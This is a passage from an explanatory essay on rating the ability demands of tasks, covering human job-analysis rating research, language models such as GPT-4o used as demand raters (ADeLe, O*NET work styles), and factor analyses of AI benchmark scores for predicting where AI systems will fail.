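People with the same job title often do different work, so some differences between their ratings are real rather than errors. Morgeson and Campion regard the problem of separating the two as unsolved. A Virginia Tech thesis, *Interrater Agreement of Incumbent Job Specification Importance Ratings* (2003), used ratings by 38,041 US federal employees in 61 occupations of how important various worker requirements were to their jobs. Agreement fell short of acceptable levels in nearly every case, and long-serving employees agreed little better than others. According to the thesis, the most likely explanation is that each job title covered several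 distinct kinds of work. If so, the remedy would be to divide the jobs before rating them, and better training for the raters would not have helped much.

### Inflated ratings of ability

Averaging doesn't remove errors that all point in the same direction. Morgeson, Delaney-Klinger and colleagues (2004), in *Self-Presentation Processes in Job Analysis*, tested whether people exaggerate the abilities their jobs require. They surveyed clerical employees of a large public organisation in the United States and analysed 431 replies. Half the employees saw a list of tasks, such as recording phone messages, and the other half saw the same list with "ability to" in front of each item. Both groups marked the items that were part of their job.

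Although the content was identical, employees accepted significantly more items in 11 of the 12 areas of work when the items were worded as abilities rather than tasks. The researchers also planted 14 false items, including the use of a computer for "fundamental analysis", which did not exist in that organisation. Employees marked an average of 1.00 of these when they were worded as tasks and 2.04 when they were worded as abilities.

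The average ability rating did not reveal the problem. It was often lower than the average task rating, because the extra abilities that people accepted were minor and got low scores. An analyst who looked only at averages could have concluded that employees were rating themselves modestly.

Weekley, Labrador and colleagues (2019) note in *Job analysis ratings and criterion-related validity* that the same pattern did not appear when Morgeson and colleagues collected ratings from supervisors and job analysts. But Theologus and Fleishman's students also gave high ratings to abilities that seemed to play little part in the laboratory tasks, and they had nothing to gain from overrating them, so self-presentation can't be the whole explanation. If a demand profile for AI includes an ability the task doesn't need, the company could predict a failure that never happens, which is another reason to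 leave the ability ratings to trained raters.

### Whether abilities are harder to rate than tasks

Raters have to infer abilities from the work, so we would expect them to disagree more about abilities than about tasks. The largest test of this idea is Dierdorff and Morgeson's *Effects of descriptor specificity and observability on incumbent work analysis ratings* (2009), in which 47,137 incumbents in more than 300 occupations rated the importance of tasks, responsibilities, knowledge, skills and traits. Ratings of traits and other things that are neither specific nor easy to observe were less reliable, and more of their variation came from raters' individual perceptions.

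Two smaller studies give less clear evidence. In the thesis on federal employees, raters agreed about as much on abstract requirements as on concrete ones. An earlier Virginia Tech thesis, *Behavioral specificity and reliability in job analysis and job specification* (1991), compared a questionnaire about work behaviour with one about traits and found them similarly reliable, with only marginal support for the idea that specific items do better. On balance, the large study is more convincing about reliability because it compared five kinds of description across a wide range of jobs. The thesis on federal employees measured agreement rather than reliability, and if each job title did cover several kinds of work, that variety could have hidden a smaller effect of abstract wording.

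The 1991 thesis also compared raters who knew a job well, slightly or hardly at all. Those who hardly knew it were less reliable than those who knew it well. Raters therefore need good information about the work, even if they have practiced with the definitions.

In *Modeling Error Variance in Job Specification Ratings*, Van Iddekinge, Putka and colleagues (2005) collected ratings of worker requirements from 381 people at three levels in five organisations. The raters put the requirements in different orders, but their organisation, level and demographic characteristics did not account for the differences, which seemed to come from the individual raters. Averaging over more raters would reduce the effect of these differences, but choosing raters from the same level or department probably would not.

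### Whether agreement shows accuracy

Raters can agree and still all be wrong, so checking the accuracy of their ratings requires a standard to compare them with. In 2000 the *Journal of Organizational Behavior* published a debate about what that standard should be.

Harvey and Wilson's *Yes Virginia, There Is an Objective Reality in Job Analysis* defends an objective standard. According to Dierdorff and Wilson, Harvey and Wilson kept the term "job analysis" for data about work activities and called the inference to worker attributes "job specification". Harvey later applied an objective standard to O*NET in a study with Gibson, *Holistic versus decomposed ratings of general dimensions of work activity*, which compared O*NET's broad ratings with ratings built up from more detailed questions. Gibson and Harvey insisted that data with so many uses in managing people must be "both accurate and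 verifiable". A company can verify that claims handlers compare the date of an invoice with the date of an accident, but it can't verify in the same way that doing so takes problem sensitivity at level 4.

In *Accuracy or consequential validity*, Sanchez and Levine (2000) doubted that research on accuracy was worth much. They saw little practical value in agreement between raters or closeness to a stand-in for the true rating. They would judge a job analysis by its consequences, such as whether it leads to better decisions about hiring or training. In a later chapter, *Evaluating Work Analysis in the 21st Century*, they supported research on reliability but still gave more weight to consequences.

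Morgeson and Campion (2000), in *Accuracy in job analysis*, agreed that a job has no single true description, because jobs change and people partly shape their own. But they objected that consequences measure usefulness, which is not the same as accuracy. They proposed examining three inferences instead:

- from the work people actually do to a written list of tasks
- from the capacities that the work draws on to a written list of abilities
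- from the list of tasks to the list of abilities, meaning that someone needs these abilities to do these tasks.

The link between tasks and abilities is at most as reliable as the two lists it connects. O*NET's analysts skip that link and rate the abilities for an occupation directly. This takes fewer judgements, but Morgeson and Campion point out that it relies on the assumption that anyone with the listed abilities will be able to do the work. Any prediction that an AI system will succeed because its ability profile meets the demand profile relies on the same assumption.

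Sanchez and Levine's standard seems the most useful for predicting AI failure, because a company can record whether the system succeeded and compare the result with the prediction. Research on human workers has begun to use such outside checks. For example, Weekley and colleagues compared the rated importance of personality traits with how well tests of those traits predicted job performance, and found correlations of around 0.50 in three of four samples. Morgeson and Campion's approach is useful when a prediction fails, because it gives the company separate possible sources of error to check.

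Reliability still limits how well the ratings can predict failure. In classical test theory, the standard model of measurement error, a rating can't be expected to correlate with any outcome more strongly than the square root of its reliability. That ceiling is 0.58 for a single rater with a reliability of 0.33 and 0.89 for a panel with a reliability of 0.80. Adding raters raises the ceiling, but it doesn't correct a mistake they all make, such as picturing only routine claims.

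## Language models as raters of task demands

Adding human raters is expensive. If the insurance company had three people rate each incoming claim on three abilities, 1,000 claims a month would require 9,000 ratings.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wanted to rate 16,108 test questions on 18 scales, a total of 289,944 ratings. At one minute per rating, one person would need about 4,800 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. The researchers used a language model instead, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and named the rated collection ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". *Nature* published the work in 2026.

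### How a model rates a task

Each prompt gave GPT-4o the rubric for one ability, the text of the question, and an instruction to reason step by step and finish with a whole number from 0 to 5. GPT-4o rated each question 18 times, once for each scale. Using separate prompts may reduce halo effects, since no prompt includes the question's ratings for other abilities.

The rubrics work like Fleishman's scales. Each one defines an ability and describes the levels from 0 (not required) to 5 (which includes anything harder), with three example tasks per level. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the ratings with a psychological test in which Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look for the marble might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

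People still have to write and test the rubrics, which takes a lot of expert time. After that, each new rating takes little computing.

For an insurance claim, the prompt would contain the company's own scale for problem sensitivity, the claim and the policy. It should also contain everything else the AI agent will receive. A rater given the claim form but not the repair invoice cannot detect that their dates conflict.

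### How closely models agree with people

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five people rated a sample of 900 questions, 50 for each scale. They then reached a consensus using the Delphi method, in which members of a group compare their separate judgements and revise them. The table shows r_WG on six of the scales, first among the five people before they reached consensus, and then between their consensus and each of three models.

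| Scale | Five people | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Knowledge of natural sciences | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Knowledge of formal sciences, such as mathematics | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Knowledge of applied sciences | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Knowledge of social sciences and humanities | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
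| Mean of all 18 scales | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

Zhou and colleagues report a mean of 0.74 for Llama, but Llama's figures for the 18 scales average 0.77. Llama is by far the smallest of the three models, and its agreement varies most from scale to scale.

The people's 0.83 measures the spread of five individual opinions, while GPT-4o's 0.86 compares one model with the consensus the group had already reached. GPT-4o's higher score therefore doesn't mean that it rates better than a person. It would have been fairer to compare a sixth person with the same consensus.

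Ratings can also contain more error than an r_WG of 0.86 suggests. On a six-level scale, two ratings that differ by one level have an r_WG of 0.83. A model that rated every task one level too high would do almost as well as GPT-4o, even though an error of one level can reverse a prediction. A mean of 0.86 would result if about four in five ratings were one level off and the rest were exact. In practice, a few ratings were further off and more than one in five were exact.

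Some of the agreement was also easy to reach. On the scale for spatial reasoning, GPT-4o and the people both gave 29 of the 50 questions a 0. Knowing that a question needs no spatial reasoning is useful, but such questions don't show whether the model can distinguish level 3 from level 4.

All three models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Newer models may well rate better, since the smallest model here did worst. They may also use the scale differently, so a company that changes its rating model should have the new one rate some of the old tasks before comparing results.

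### How closely models agree with each other

Prunty and colleagues wrote rubrics for a different list of 18 abilities and had OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash rate about 19,500 benchmark questions. They compared the models' ratings with each other, not with people's ratings. The table gives the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings, the average difference in levels, and the share of questions on which the ratings were within one level of each other.

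| Ability | Rank correlation | Average difference | Within one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind (reasoning about what others believe and want) | 0.81 | 0.45 | 88% |
| Emotion perception and empathy | 0.72 | 0.16 | 97% |
| Causal reasoning | 0.67 | 0.53 | 94% |
| Language | 0.46 | 0.50 | 96% |
| Working memory | 0.39 | 0.93 | 77% |
| Mental simulation (imagining what might happen) | 0.38 | 0.82 | 78% |
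| Attention and inhibitory control | 0.09 | 0.87 | 79% |
| Prospective memory (remembering to do something later) | −0.03 | 0.66 | 82% |

Prunty and colleagues dropped attention and prospective memory because the models' rankings of the questions on these two abilities were almost uncorrelated. The correlations for the other 16 abilities ranged from 0.38 to 0.81.

For the two dropped abilities, the models' ratings were still within one level of each other on about four questions in five. This can happen when most ratings fall in a narrow part of the scale, because even unrelated ratings will then be close together. A company that checked only this measure of agreement would have kept both abilities.

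The two models' ratings for language were nearly always within one level of each other, but their correlation was only 0.46. The correlation was probably low because the questions differed little in their language demands, as with selective attention in O*NET. When Prunty and colleagues averaged the models' ratings, 97% of the questions were at level 1 or 2 for language.

GPT-4o also gave higher ratings than Gemini for cognitive flexibility, while Gemini gave higher ratings for semantic memory (memory for facts). Prunty and colleagues averaged the two models' ratings to reduce such biases, but the averaged ratings are still much less dependable for mental simulation than for theory of mind. By the Spearman-Brown formula, their reliability is about 0.55 for mental simulation, where the two models correlated at 0.38, and about 0.90 for theory of mind, where they correlated at 0.81.

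### Machine ratings of whole occupations

Industrial psychologists have also tried to replace panels with software. In *Evaluating a Natural Language Processing Approach*, Putka and other colleagues trained a program to estimate experts' ratings from only a job's description and task list. They used 963 O*NET occupations and 229 more from a large organisation. On occupations left out of training, the program's estimates correlated with the experts' ratings at about 0.74 to 0.84, depending on the kind of rating.

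Such a program learns from earlier ratings, so it needs many of them for every ability. A language model can start from a rubric and a few examples, which makes it practical for an ability that nobody has rated before. The program also estimated how important each area of knowledge, skill or ability was, but not the level of each that the job required.

In December 2025, O*NET published a report on using language models to rate 21 work styles in 891 occupations. Work styles are tendencies such as dependability and empathy, so the ratings describe personality rather than ability. The tests behind the ratings are still informative because they compared models with two separate groups of people.

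Putka, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Hybrid Artificial Intelligence-Expert Method to Develop Work Style Ratings*, recruited five academic experts on personality at work and eight O*NET analysts. Both groups rated 125 occupations on a scale from −3 (a high level of the trait seriously harms performance) to +3 (it helps a great deal). The researchers took the experts' averages as the standard and tried out different prompts:

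- With only the job's name, description and tasks, the model's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.70.
- Examples of occupations with low, middling and high ratings raised the correlation to 0.77.
- Further information about the job's skills and working conditions made no difference.
- A version that asked the model to reason step by step did no better.
- More examples, chosen separately for each work style to cover more of the scale, raised the correlation to 0.82.

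Anchors therefore helped the model more than extra facts about the job did. For the final ratings, Putka and colleagues ran the best prompt three times on each of three models and averaged the nine results.

| | Models | Analysts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings averaged | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Mean reliability | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Mean correlation with the experts | 0.84 | 0.76 | – |
| The same, without occupations used as examples | 0.80 | 0.75 | – |

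The bottom row is the fairest comparison, because the prompts contained some of the experts' own ratings as examples, and in that row the models' lead over the analysts is small. Removing the examples lowered the correlation substantially for some work styles, from 0.69 to 0.51 for humility and from 0.66 to 0.47 for dependability. The experts thought dependability helpful in nearly every occupation, so there was again little variation in their ratings for the models to match.

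Before correction, the models gave higher average ratings than the experts on all 21 work styles, by 0.44 points on average. Putka and colleagues rescaled the models' ratings to match the experts' average and spread, which is why they call the method a hybrid. After rescaling, 82% of the models' ratings were within half a point of the experts'. Part of that closeness is automatic, because the researchers rescaled and checked the ratings on the same 125 occupations.

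A correlation can't reveal this kind of inflation, so the insurance company would need human ratings of at least a sample of its own tasks to find and correct it.

### Errors that raters share

The O*NET models' ratings agreed much more closely with each other than with the experts' ratings. Two sets of ratings with reliabilities of 0.98 and 0.84 should correlate at about 0.91 (the square root of the product of the reliabilities) if they differ only by random error. The actual correlation was 0.84, or 0.80 without the example occupations. The models' ratings therefore seem to have differed from the experts' in some shared, systematic ways, which running the models more often would not have removed.

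Two of the three models were versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so 0.98 may also be too high an estimate of how well a new set of models would agree. Comparing models from different developers is a better check, but their ratings still aren't independent because the models are trained on much of the same text.

That text includes common beliefs about jobs. After the rescaling, the models rated the eight occupations that need little or no preparation 0.17 points lower than the experts did, and 0.40 points lower for perseverance. They rated occupations that need extensive preparation 0.05 points higher than the experts did. Rating a stereotype of the job, an error Morgeson and Campion list, would produce this pattern. But eight occupations are too few to establish that the models did this, and Putka and colleagues advise against reading much into the difference.

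Human ratings can be wrong too, and Zhou and colleagues say that their five raters' consensus is not the truth about what a question demands. For a question about the results of fertilisation, the human raters gave 0 for knowledge of applied sciences and GPT-4o gave 4. Perhaps the human raters counted fertilisation as natural science, which has its own scale. GPT-4o answered the question correctly, but that doesn't show which rating was better, because a system that knows enough can answer a level 4 question. A model that matched the human raters perfectly would also have given a 0, whether or not that was right.

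### Wording and length

A rater might respond to how a task looks instead of what it requires. To test this, Zhou and colleagues shuffled the answer options in 200 multiple-choice questions, which shouldn't change what the questions demand, and had GPT-4o rate them again. Mean agreement between the old and new ratings (r_WG) was 0.92, which they describe as near perfect. The lowest was 0.74, for everyday knowledge.

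However, by the same arithmetic as before, 0.92 would result if about half of the ratings had moved by one level. Some of the movement may be ordinary variation between runs, which the company could measure by having the model rate the same task twice without changing anything. Averaging several runs, as Putka and colleagues did, would reduce this variation.

Length is a more likely source of bias in office work, where one claim may come with two pages and another with sixty. ADeLe has a separate scale for length, called volume. Ten easy additions take more work than one and give more chances to slip, but they require no more quantitative reasoning. The rater can record the extra work on the volume scale but may still let length affect the other ratings. Shuffling answer options can't test for this, because it leaves the length unchanged. The company could test for it by adding irrelevant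 correspondence to a claim and checking whether the rating for deductive reasoning goes up.

### Whether a model can rate what it can't do

Using a language model to rate tasks for language models may seem circular. Suppose a repair invoice is dated before the accident and the rating model fails to detect the discrepancy. It will treat the claim as routine and give it a 2 for problem sensitivity. If the AI agent that handles the claim has the same weakness, the company will predict success on a claim that the agent will get wrong.

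Prunty and colleagues reply that the two models have different roles. The rater applies a rubric that contains human experts' judgement, and nobody is testing its ability to do the task. They add that earlier work established that models apply rubrics much as human experts do.

This is a good answer to the worry that models set their own standard of difficulty. People can also often judge a task they couldn't perform. For example, a reader can see that a proof requires advanced mathematics without being able to write it. But this answer doesn't cover cases like the invoice, where the difficulty lies in noticing something. A rubric can't help a rater who has missed the fact that makes the task hard. Prunty and colleagues also had to drop two scales, which shows that good agreement on one set of rubrics doesn't guarantee it on another.

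Zhou and colleagues correlated the differences between GPT-4o's ratings and human ratings with GPT-4o's own failures on the same questions. The average correlation over the 18 scales was −0.06, and they concluded that the two were mostly unrelated.

The correlations behind this average range from −0.35 for attention to 0.38 for knowledge of applied sciences. With 50 questions per scale, chance alone would produce a correlation stronger than 0.28 in either direction about one time in 20, or on about one of the 18 scales, but five scales had correlations that strong. GPT-4o's rating errors may therefore be related to its failures on some abilities, with positive and negative correlations that cancel out in the average.

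Predictions of GPT-4o's successes and failures were almost as accurate when DeepSeek-V3 supplied the demand ratings (AUROC 0.876) as when GPT-4o did (0.881). Their accuracy therefore didn't depend on GPT-4o rating its own test, but weaknesses shared by both models could still have harmed the predictions.

A company can lower the risk by choosing a rating model from a different developer than its agent's. It could also give the rater the correct decision and the reasons for it, which ADeLe's prompt did not include. Those reasons would mention the conflicting dates, so the rater would only have to judge how hard they are to notice. This works for claims that an experienced handler has already settled. For a new claim, the rater has to find the conflict itself because nobody has the answer yet.

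## Which abilities should be on the list

Human and machine raters can only rate the abilities on their list. If the insurance company's list left out problem sensitivity, raters wouldn't record how hard it is to notice a repair invoice dated before the accident, and a suspicious claim could get the same demand profile as a routine one. O*NET's list, like many others, goes back to tests that psychologists gave to people. Whether it suits AI depends partly on how the psychologists derived the abilities from those tests.

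### How psychologists derived human abilities

Psychologists give many tests to many people, calculate how strongly each pair of tests correlates, and use factor analysis to look for a few underlying factors that could produce those correlations. Suppose several hundred people take tests of vocabulary, reading, arithmetic and algebra. Vocabulary correlates with reading at 0.7, arithmetic correlates with algebra at 0.7, and every other pair correlates at 0.3. A single factor can't produce this pattern, but two can, one for vocabulary and reading and one for arithmetic and algebra. The analyst then names each factor after what its tests have in common, perhaps "verbal ability" and "numerical ability".

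A test's loading is the strength of its link to a factor. Two tests of the same factor should correlate at the product of their loadings, so all four tests here could have a loading of 0.84 (0.84 × 0.84 ≈ 0.7). The correlations of 0.3 then imply that the two factors correlate at about 0.43. So people who are good with words tend to be fairly good with numbers, and the analyst can account for that with a more general factor above the other two.

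Kyllonen traces the history of research on cognitive abilities in *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence and robotics*, a chapter of the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021). Charles Spearman found in 1904 that a single general factor explained the correlations among his tests quite well. In 1938 Louis Thurstone gave a broader set of tests to college students and found seven narrower abilities, including number facility and perceptual speed. Later researchers showed that both could be right if the abilities formed a hierarchy. In a 1993 book, John Carroll reanalysed 460 sets of test data and put a general factor at the top, eight broad abilities below it and many narrow ones at the bottom. Others merged his scheme with one by John Horn and Raymond Cattell to form the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model.

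Researchers have to use a lot of judgement when they interpret the statistics. Carroll decided whether factors from different studies were the same ability largely by reading the tests himself. Wendy Johnson, who helped develop a rival to CHC, said that factor analysis "spits back at us only what we put into it". Kyllonen also reports criticism that CHC includes too many abilities with too little evidence for each.

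Fleishman's list draws indirectly on the same research. According to I/O Solutions, he collected the abilities that earlier studies had identified, adjusted their definitions to describe tasks, and had psychologists review the merged list. The two schemes differ because Fleishman wanted to describe work, while the CHC researchers wanted to explain people's test scores.

| | Fleishman | Cattell-Horn-Carroll |
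|---|---|---|
| Structure | 52 abilities side by side | One general factor, about ten broad abilities and about 80 narrow ones |
| Body and senses | 31 of the 52 abilities | Mainly visual and auditory processing |
| Acquired knowledge | Not included | Included, as "crystallised intelligence" |
| Reasoning | Deductive, inductive and mathematical reasoning each have a scale | All are narrow abilities within "fluid intelligence" |

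Fleishman's list is easier to use than CHC for rating tasks. Almost any difficult office task requires fluid intelligence, one of CHC's broad abilities, so a rating for it would do little to distinguish applying a policy's rules from spotting a pattern across claims. CHC is better at showing which abilities are correlated in people.

### What nearly all adults can do

Suppose the psychologists add a fifth test, naming letters of the alphabet, and every adult gets full marks. Scores that don't vary can't correlate with anything, so the analysis will find no letter-naming factor, even though everyone needed that ability to do the reading test.

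The psychologist Phillip Ackerman argues in *Abilities and skills*, another chapter of the OECD volume, that theories of human ability are the wrong starting point for deciding whether AI can replace people. Since the early 1900s, psychologists have designed ability tests to predict which people will do better than others at school or work. The tests don't show whether someone can do a particular job, and they largely ignore what nearly every adult can do. Ackerman knows of no suitable taxonomy of those near-universal skills, which range from picking up objects of different shapes to recognising letters and understanding ordinary speech.

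People can quickly learn to sort mail or clear restaurant tables because they can already read handwriting and handle a glass. Those jobs were hard for machines, while work that takes people years to learn, such as reading X-rays, can be easier for a machine with a large enough database. An AI system could therefore meet every demand on a list made for people and still fail because of a demand the list leaves out.

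Some of Ackerman's examples are out of date because language models now handle ordinary language well. But the problem remains, and Prunty and colleagues found signs of it in six systems from Google and OpenAI. All six had low estimated ability in object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight, which people acquire as infants. The systems correctly answered 46% of the questions that required it, compared with 65% of those that required social cognition. This evidence is only suggestive, because the object permanence questions may have been harder in other ways and stronger systems have since appeared.

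Ackerman would test job knowledge and skills directly, as the US Army did with its trade tests in the First World War. He proposes these steps:

1. Survey countries for jobs that people may do only after passing a test, preferably one with both a written and a hands-on part.
2. Decide whether to compare whole jobs or single tasks.
3. Ask experts to sort the jobs or tasks into groups that require similar abilities and skills.
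4. Combine the experts' groups statistically.
5. Choose examples from each group and adapt their licensing tests for AI.

A hands-on test would reveal a missing basic skill even if nobody had thought to list it. New York's barber examination, for example, requires the candidate to cut hair. However, Hernández-Orallo argues in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, in the same volume, that success at one task is a poor guide to success at others. He noted that robots had been cleaning floors in homes for years, but none could yet properly clean a table full of objects. Licensing tests also don't exist for most of the tasks companies want to give AI. To predict how a system will do on a new task, someone still has to identify what that task has in common with tasks the system has already tried.

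### When AI does the task another way

A second objection is that a demand rating describes what a task requires of a person, but an AI system may do the task differently. This is harmless when a computer stores a speech instead of memorizing it, but it matters more when a system's method works on the test and fails on the job. Prunty and colleagues mention that a model might pass a test of theory of mind by matching it to similar puzzles in its training data. The model would get a high level for understanding what other people believe, but could still misread a customer in an unusual situation.

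An AI system can have one ability without another that usually accompanies it in people. A person who can explain an insurance rule can usually apply it, so a list made for people may need only one scale for both, but an AI system might only be able to explain it. Hernández-Orallo points out that a taxonomy based on human data can group different abilities together merely because they are correlated in people. It can also separate similar abilities because the human brain handles them differently.

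Hernández-Orallo gives one of the three main answers to which abilities should be on a list for AI. He proposes keeping two abilities separate if any system, natural or artificial, could conceivably master one and fail at the other. He and Karina Vold used this rule to combine lists from human psychology, animal cognition research and AI into 14 abilities.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, defines abilities by what a system accomplishes rather than how. By this definition, an agent succeeds if it finds the suspicious invoice, even by mechanically comparing every date in the file. The framework recommends using private test questions in several formats to guard against memorised answers, and testing the whole system, including its built-in tools.

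In a 2026 essay, the ADeLe Team argue that the starting list matters less than whether its scales predict success and failure. This is the most persuasive reply because it makes the objection testable. If an agent's level for problem sensitivity predicts how well it does on new tasks that require problem sensitivity, the company doesn't need to know whether the agent notices problems as a person would. If it doesn't, calling it an ability is misleading. The result may well differ between abilities.

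### Four lists made for AI

The table compares four recent lists. The OECD's comes from *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* (2025), which describes nine indicators that the organisation developed with computer scientists and psychologists.

| List | What is on it | How a system gets its level |
|---|---|---|
| ADeLe (Zhou and colleagues) | 11 cognitive demands: attention, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, learning and abstraction, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing what one knows, understanding other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning. Five areas of knowledge. Atypicality and volume. Also unguessability, which is not a demand | From its results on questions with rated demands |
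| Prunty and colleagues | 18 capabilities, later reduced to eight: information integration and control, language, semantic memory, action planning and simulation, instrumental reasoning, episodic memory, social cognition, object permanence | From its results on questions with rated demands |
| OECD | Nine domains: vision; manipulation; robotic intelligence; language; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; knowledge, learning and memory; metacognition and critical thinking | Experts judge the level, from 1 to 5, that AI in general has reached |
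| Google DeepMind (Burnell and colleagues) | Eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions. Two composite ones: problem solving, social cognition | From the percentage of a sample of adults that it outperforms |

Only ADeLe and the list by Prunty and colleagues put tasks and individual systems on the same scales. The OECD's levels describe the state of the art, and it warns that any particular system may lack some aspects of a level. DeepMind's percentages show how a system compares with people, but not whether it can do a given task. For example, a system that reasons better than 60% of adults might fail at a claim that 90% of adults would get wrong.

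Three of ADeLe's scales do not measure abilities. Atypicality is how unlikely the system is to have met the task before, volume is based on how long the task would take a competent person, and unguessability is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options. Without these scales, a system that memorised or guessed an answer could seem to have an ability it lacks.

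ADeLe covers only text, and many of its scales measure things that vary among adults, such as scientific knowledge. Prunty and colleagues tried harder to address Ackerman's objection by looking for capacities that all adults share. They left out O*NET's skills because those mostly distinguish one professional from another.

The lists have a good deal in common, and all four include some form of social understanding. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people worked on several of the lists. Hernández-Orallo co-wrote both ADeLe and Prunty and colleagues' report, and Kyllonen also co-wrote ADeLe. Both contributed to the OECD's project.

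### How to test a list

Kyllonen wants a taxonomy of abilities to be comprehensive but short, with little overlap and easily understood definitions. These aims lead to four tests when the goal is to predict failure.

**Raters should be able to tell the scales apart.** When two people rate the same tasks, one person's ratings for planning should correlate more strongly with the other's ratings for planning than with the other's ratings for working memory. If they don't, both people may be recording a general impression of difficulty on both scales. Checking agreement on one scale at a time, as Zhou and colleagues did with their five human raters, can't rule this out.

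**No scale is redundant.** Zhou and colleagues call two scales redundant if nobody could construct a task that is high on one and low on the other. They took low correlations between scales as evidence that such tasks exist. Most of the correlations were low or moderate, and the two above 0.8 both involved learning and abstraction. They argue that even when two scales have a correlation of 0.8, some tasks can be high on one and zero on the other.

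Prunty and colleagues used a stricter standard. They dropped two capabilities on which their raters disagreed, then merged the other 16 into eight because many of them tended to be rated high on the same questions. They did not claim that the merged capabilities were identical, but when two demands always rise together, a system's results can't show which one caused a failure.

Merging scales makes sense for measuring the system, but it can hide a demand in the task. The merged demand is the average of its parts, so a task that needs level 4 of one capability and none of the other gets a 2. If many of the company's claims are like this, it will wrongly expect a system at level 3 to succeed on them. Which demands occur together also depends on the questions, so a company should check the correlations on its own tasks before it merges any scales.

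**The list should have a scale for every frequent cause of failure.** The company can test this by collecting failures and asking which scale, if any, would have helped predict each one. Ackerman recommends a similar method, the critical incident technique, for designing tests of expertise. It starts from situations that made an unusually large difference to success or failure. On ADeLe, the invoice with the impossible date might fall under the scale for attention, identifying relevant information, or critical thinking. If raters disagree about which, the company probably needs a separate scale for noticing that something is wrong.

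ADeLe's demand levels help predict success on kinds of task that were not used to build the predictor. This shows that its list of abilities is useful, but not that it is better than another list of similar length. Choosing between two lists would require rating the same tasks on both and comparing how well each set of ratings predicts success.

### Whether AI performance has one dimension or many

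A long list of abilities would be unnecessary if AI systems differed only in overall capability, and their benchmark scores suggest that this is nearly true. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated rank correlations between benchmarks and found a median of 0.79 for pairs within a category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

Epoch therefore combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. In outline, the model is

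expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. Systems that have taken several benchmarks link the difficulties together, so the index can compare an old system with a new one even if no single benchmark suits both.

Factor analyses have found different numbers of dimensions. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, reviews three: a 2023 study that Ryan Burnell led before the DeepMind framework, one by Ilić and Gignac (2024), and one by Maimon and colleagues (2026). The table adds Zhu's own analysis and one from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026).

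| Study | Systems | Tests or benchmarks | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell's 2023 study | 29 | 27 | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A strong general factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eight factors |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | One factor, with 75% of the variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | One factor, with 79% of the variance |

The number of factors depends partly on the rule for deciding which to keep. Zhu used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than it would in random data of the same size. Each of the 12 benchmarks contributes one unit of variance. The first factor explained 9.53 units, above the random-data limit of 1.79, but the second explained only 0.91, below its limit of 1.57. Maimon and colleagues, who found eight factors, used more lenient rules and many more benchmarks.

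Progress over time also makes the general factor look stronger. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that systems released years apart will differ on almost any task. When Zhu removed the effect of release date from every benchmark, the first factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of the drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5 to 33 percentage points. Still, companies usually choose among systems of about the same age, and a single score may be less informative for that choice than the headline figures suggest.

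There are also signs of smaller dimensions. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a second component of borderline significance. Systems scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and mathematics. Ho and colleagues describe this as a common profile among Claude models, and acknowledge that no single number can fully describe what an AI system can do.

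To test whether extra dimensions help with prediction, Zhu left out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. For four benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as operating a computer through typed commands, a simple average of the other 11 explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. This small gain disappeared when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, although those methods fitted the data less well.

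### Why one factor does not mean one ability

These analyses all measure how systems differ from each other, so they have the same limitation as factor analyses of people. The ADeLe Team point out that an ability won't appear as a factor if most current systems have it or if most lack it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) notes that general intelligence in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not to the number of abilities. Three imaginary systems show the difference.

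| System | Language | Keeping track of objects |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 3 |

The two abilities are perfectly correlated, so a factor analysis would find one factor, and a single index would rank the systems correctly on every task. Suppose one task requires language at level 3 and another requires keeping track of objects at level 3. All three systems meet the first demand, but only C meets the second. Someone who knew only the index scores could not have predicted that A and B would fail the second task but not the first.

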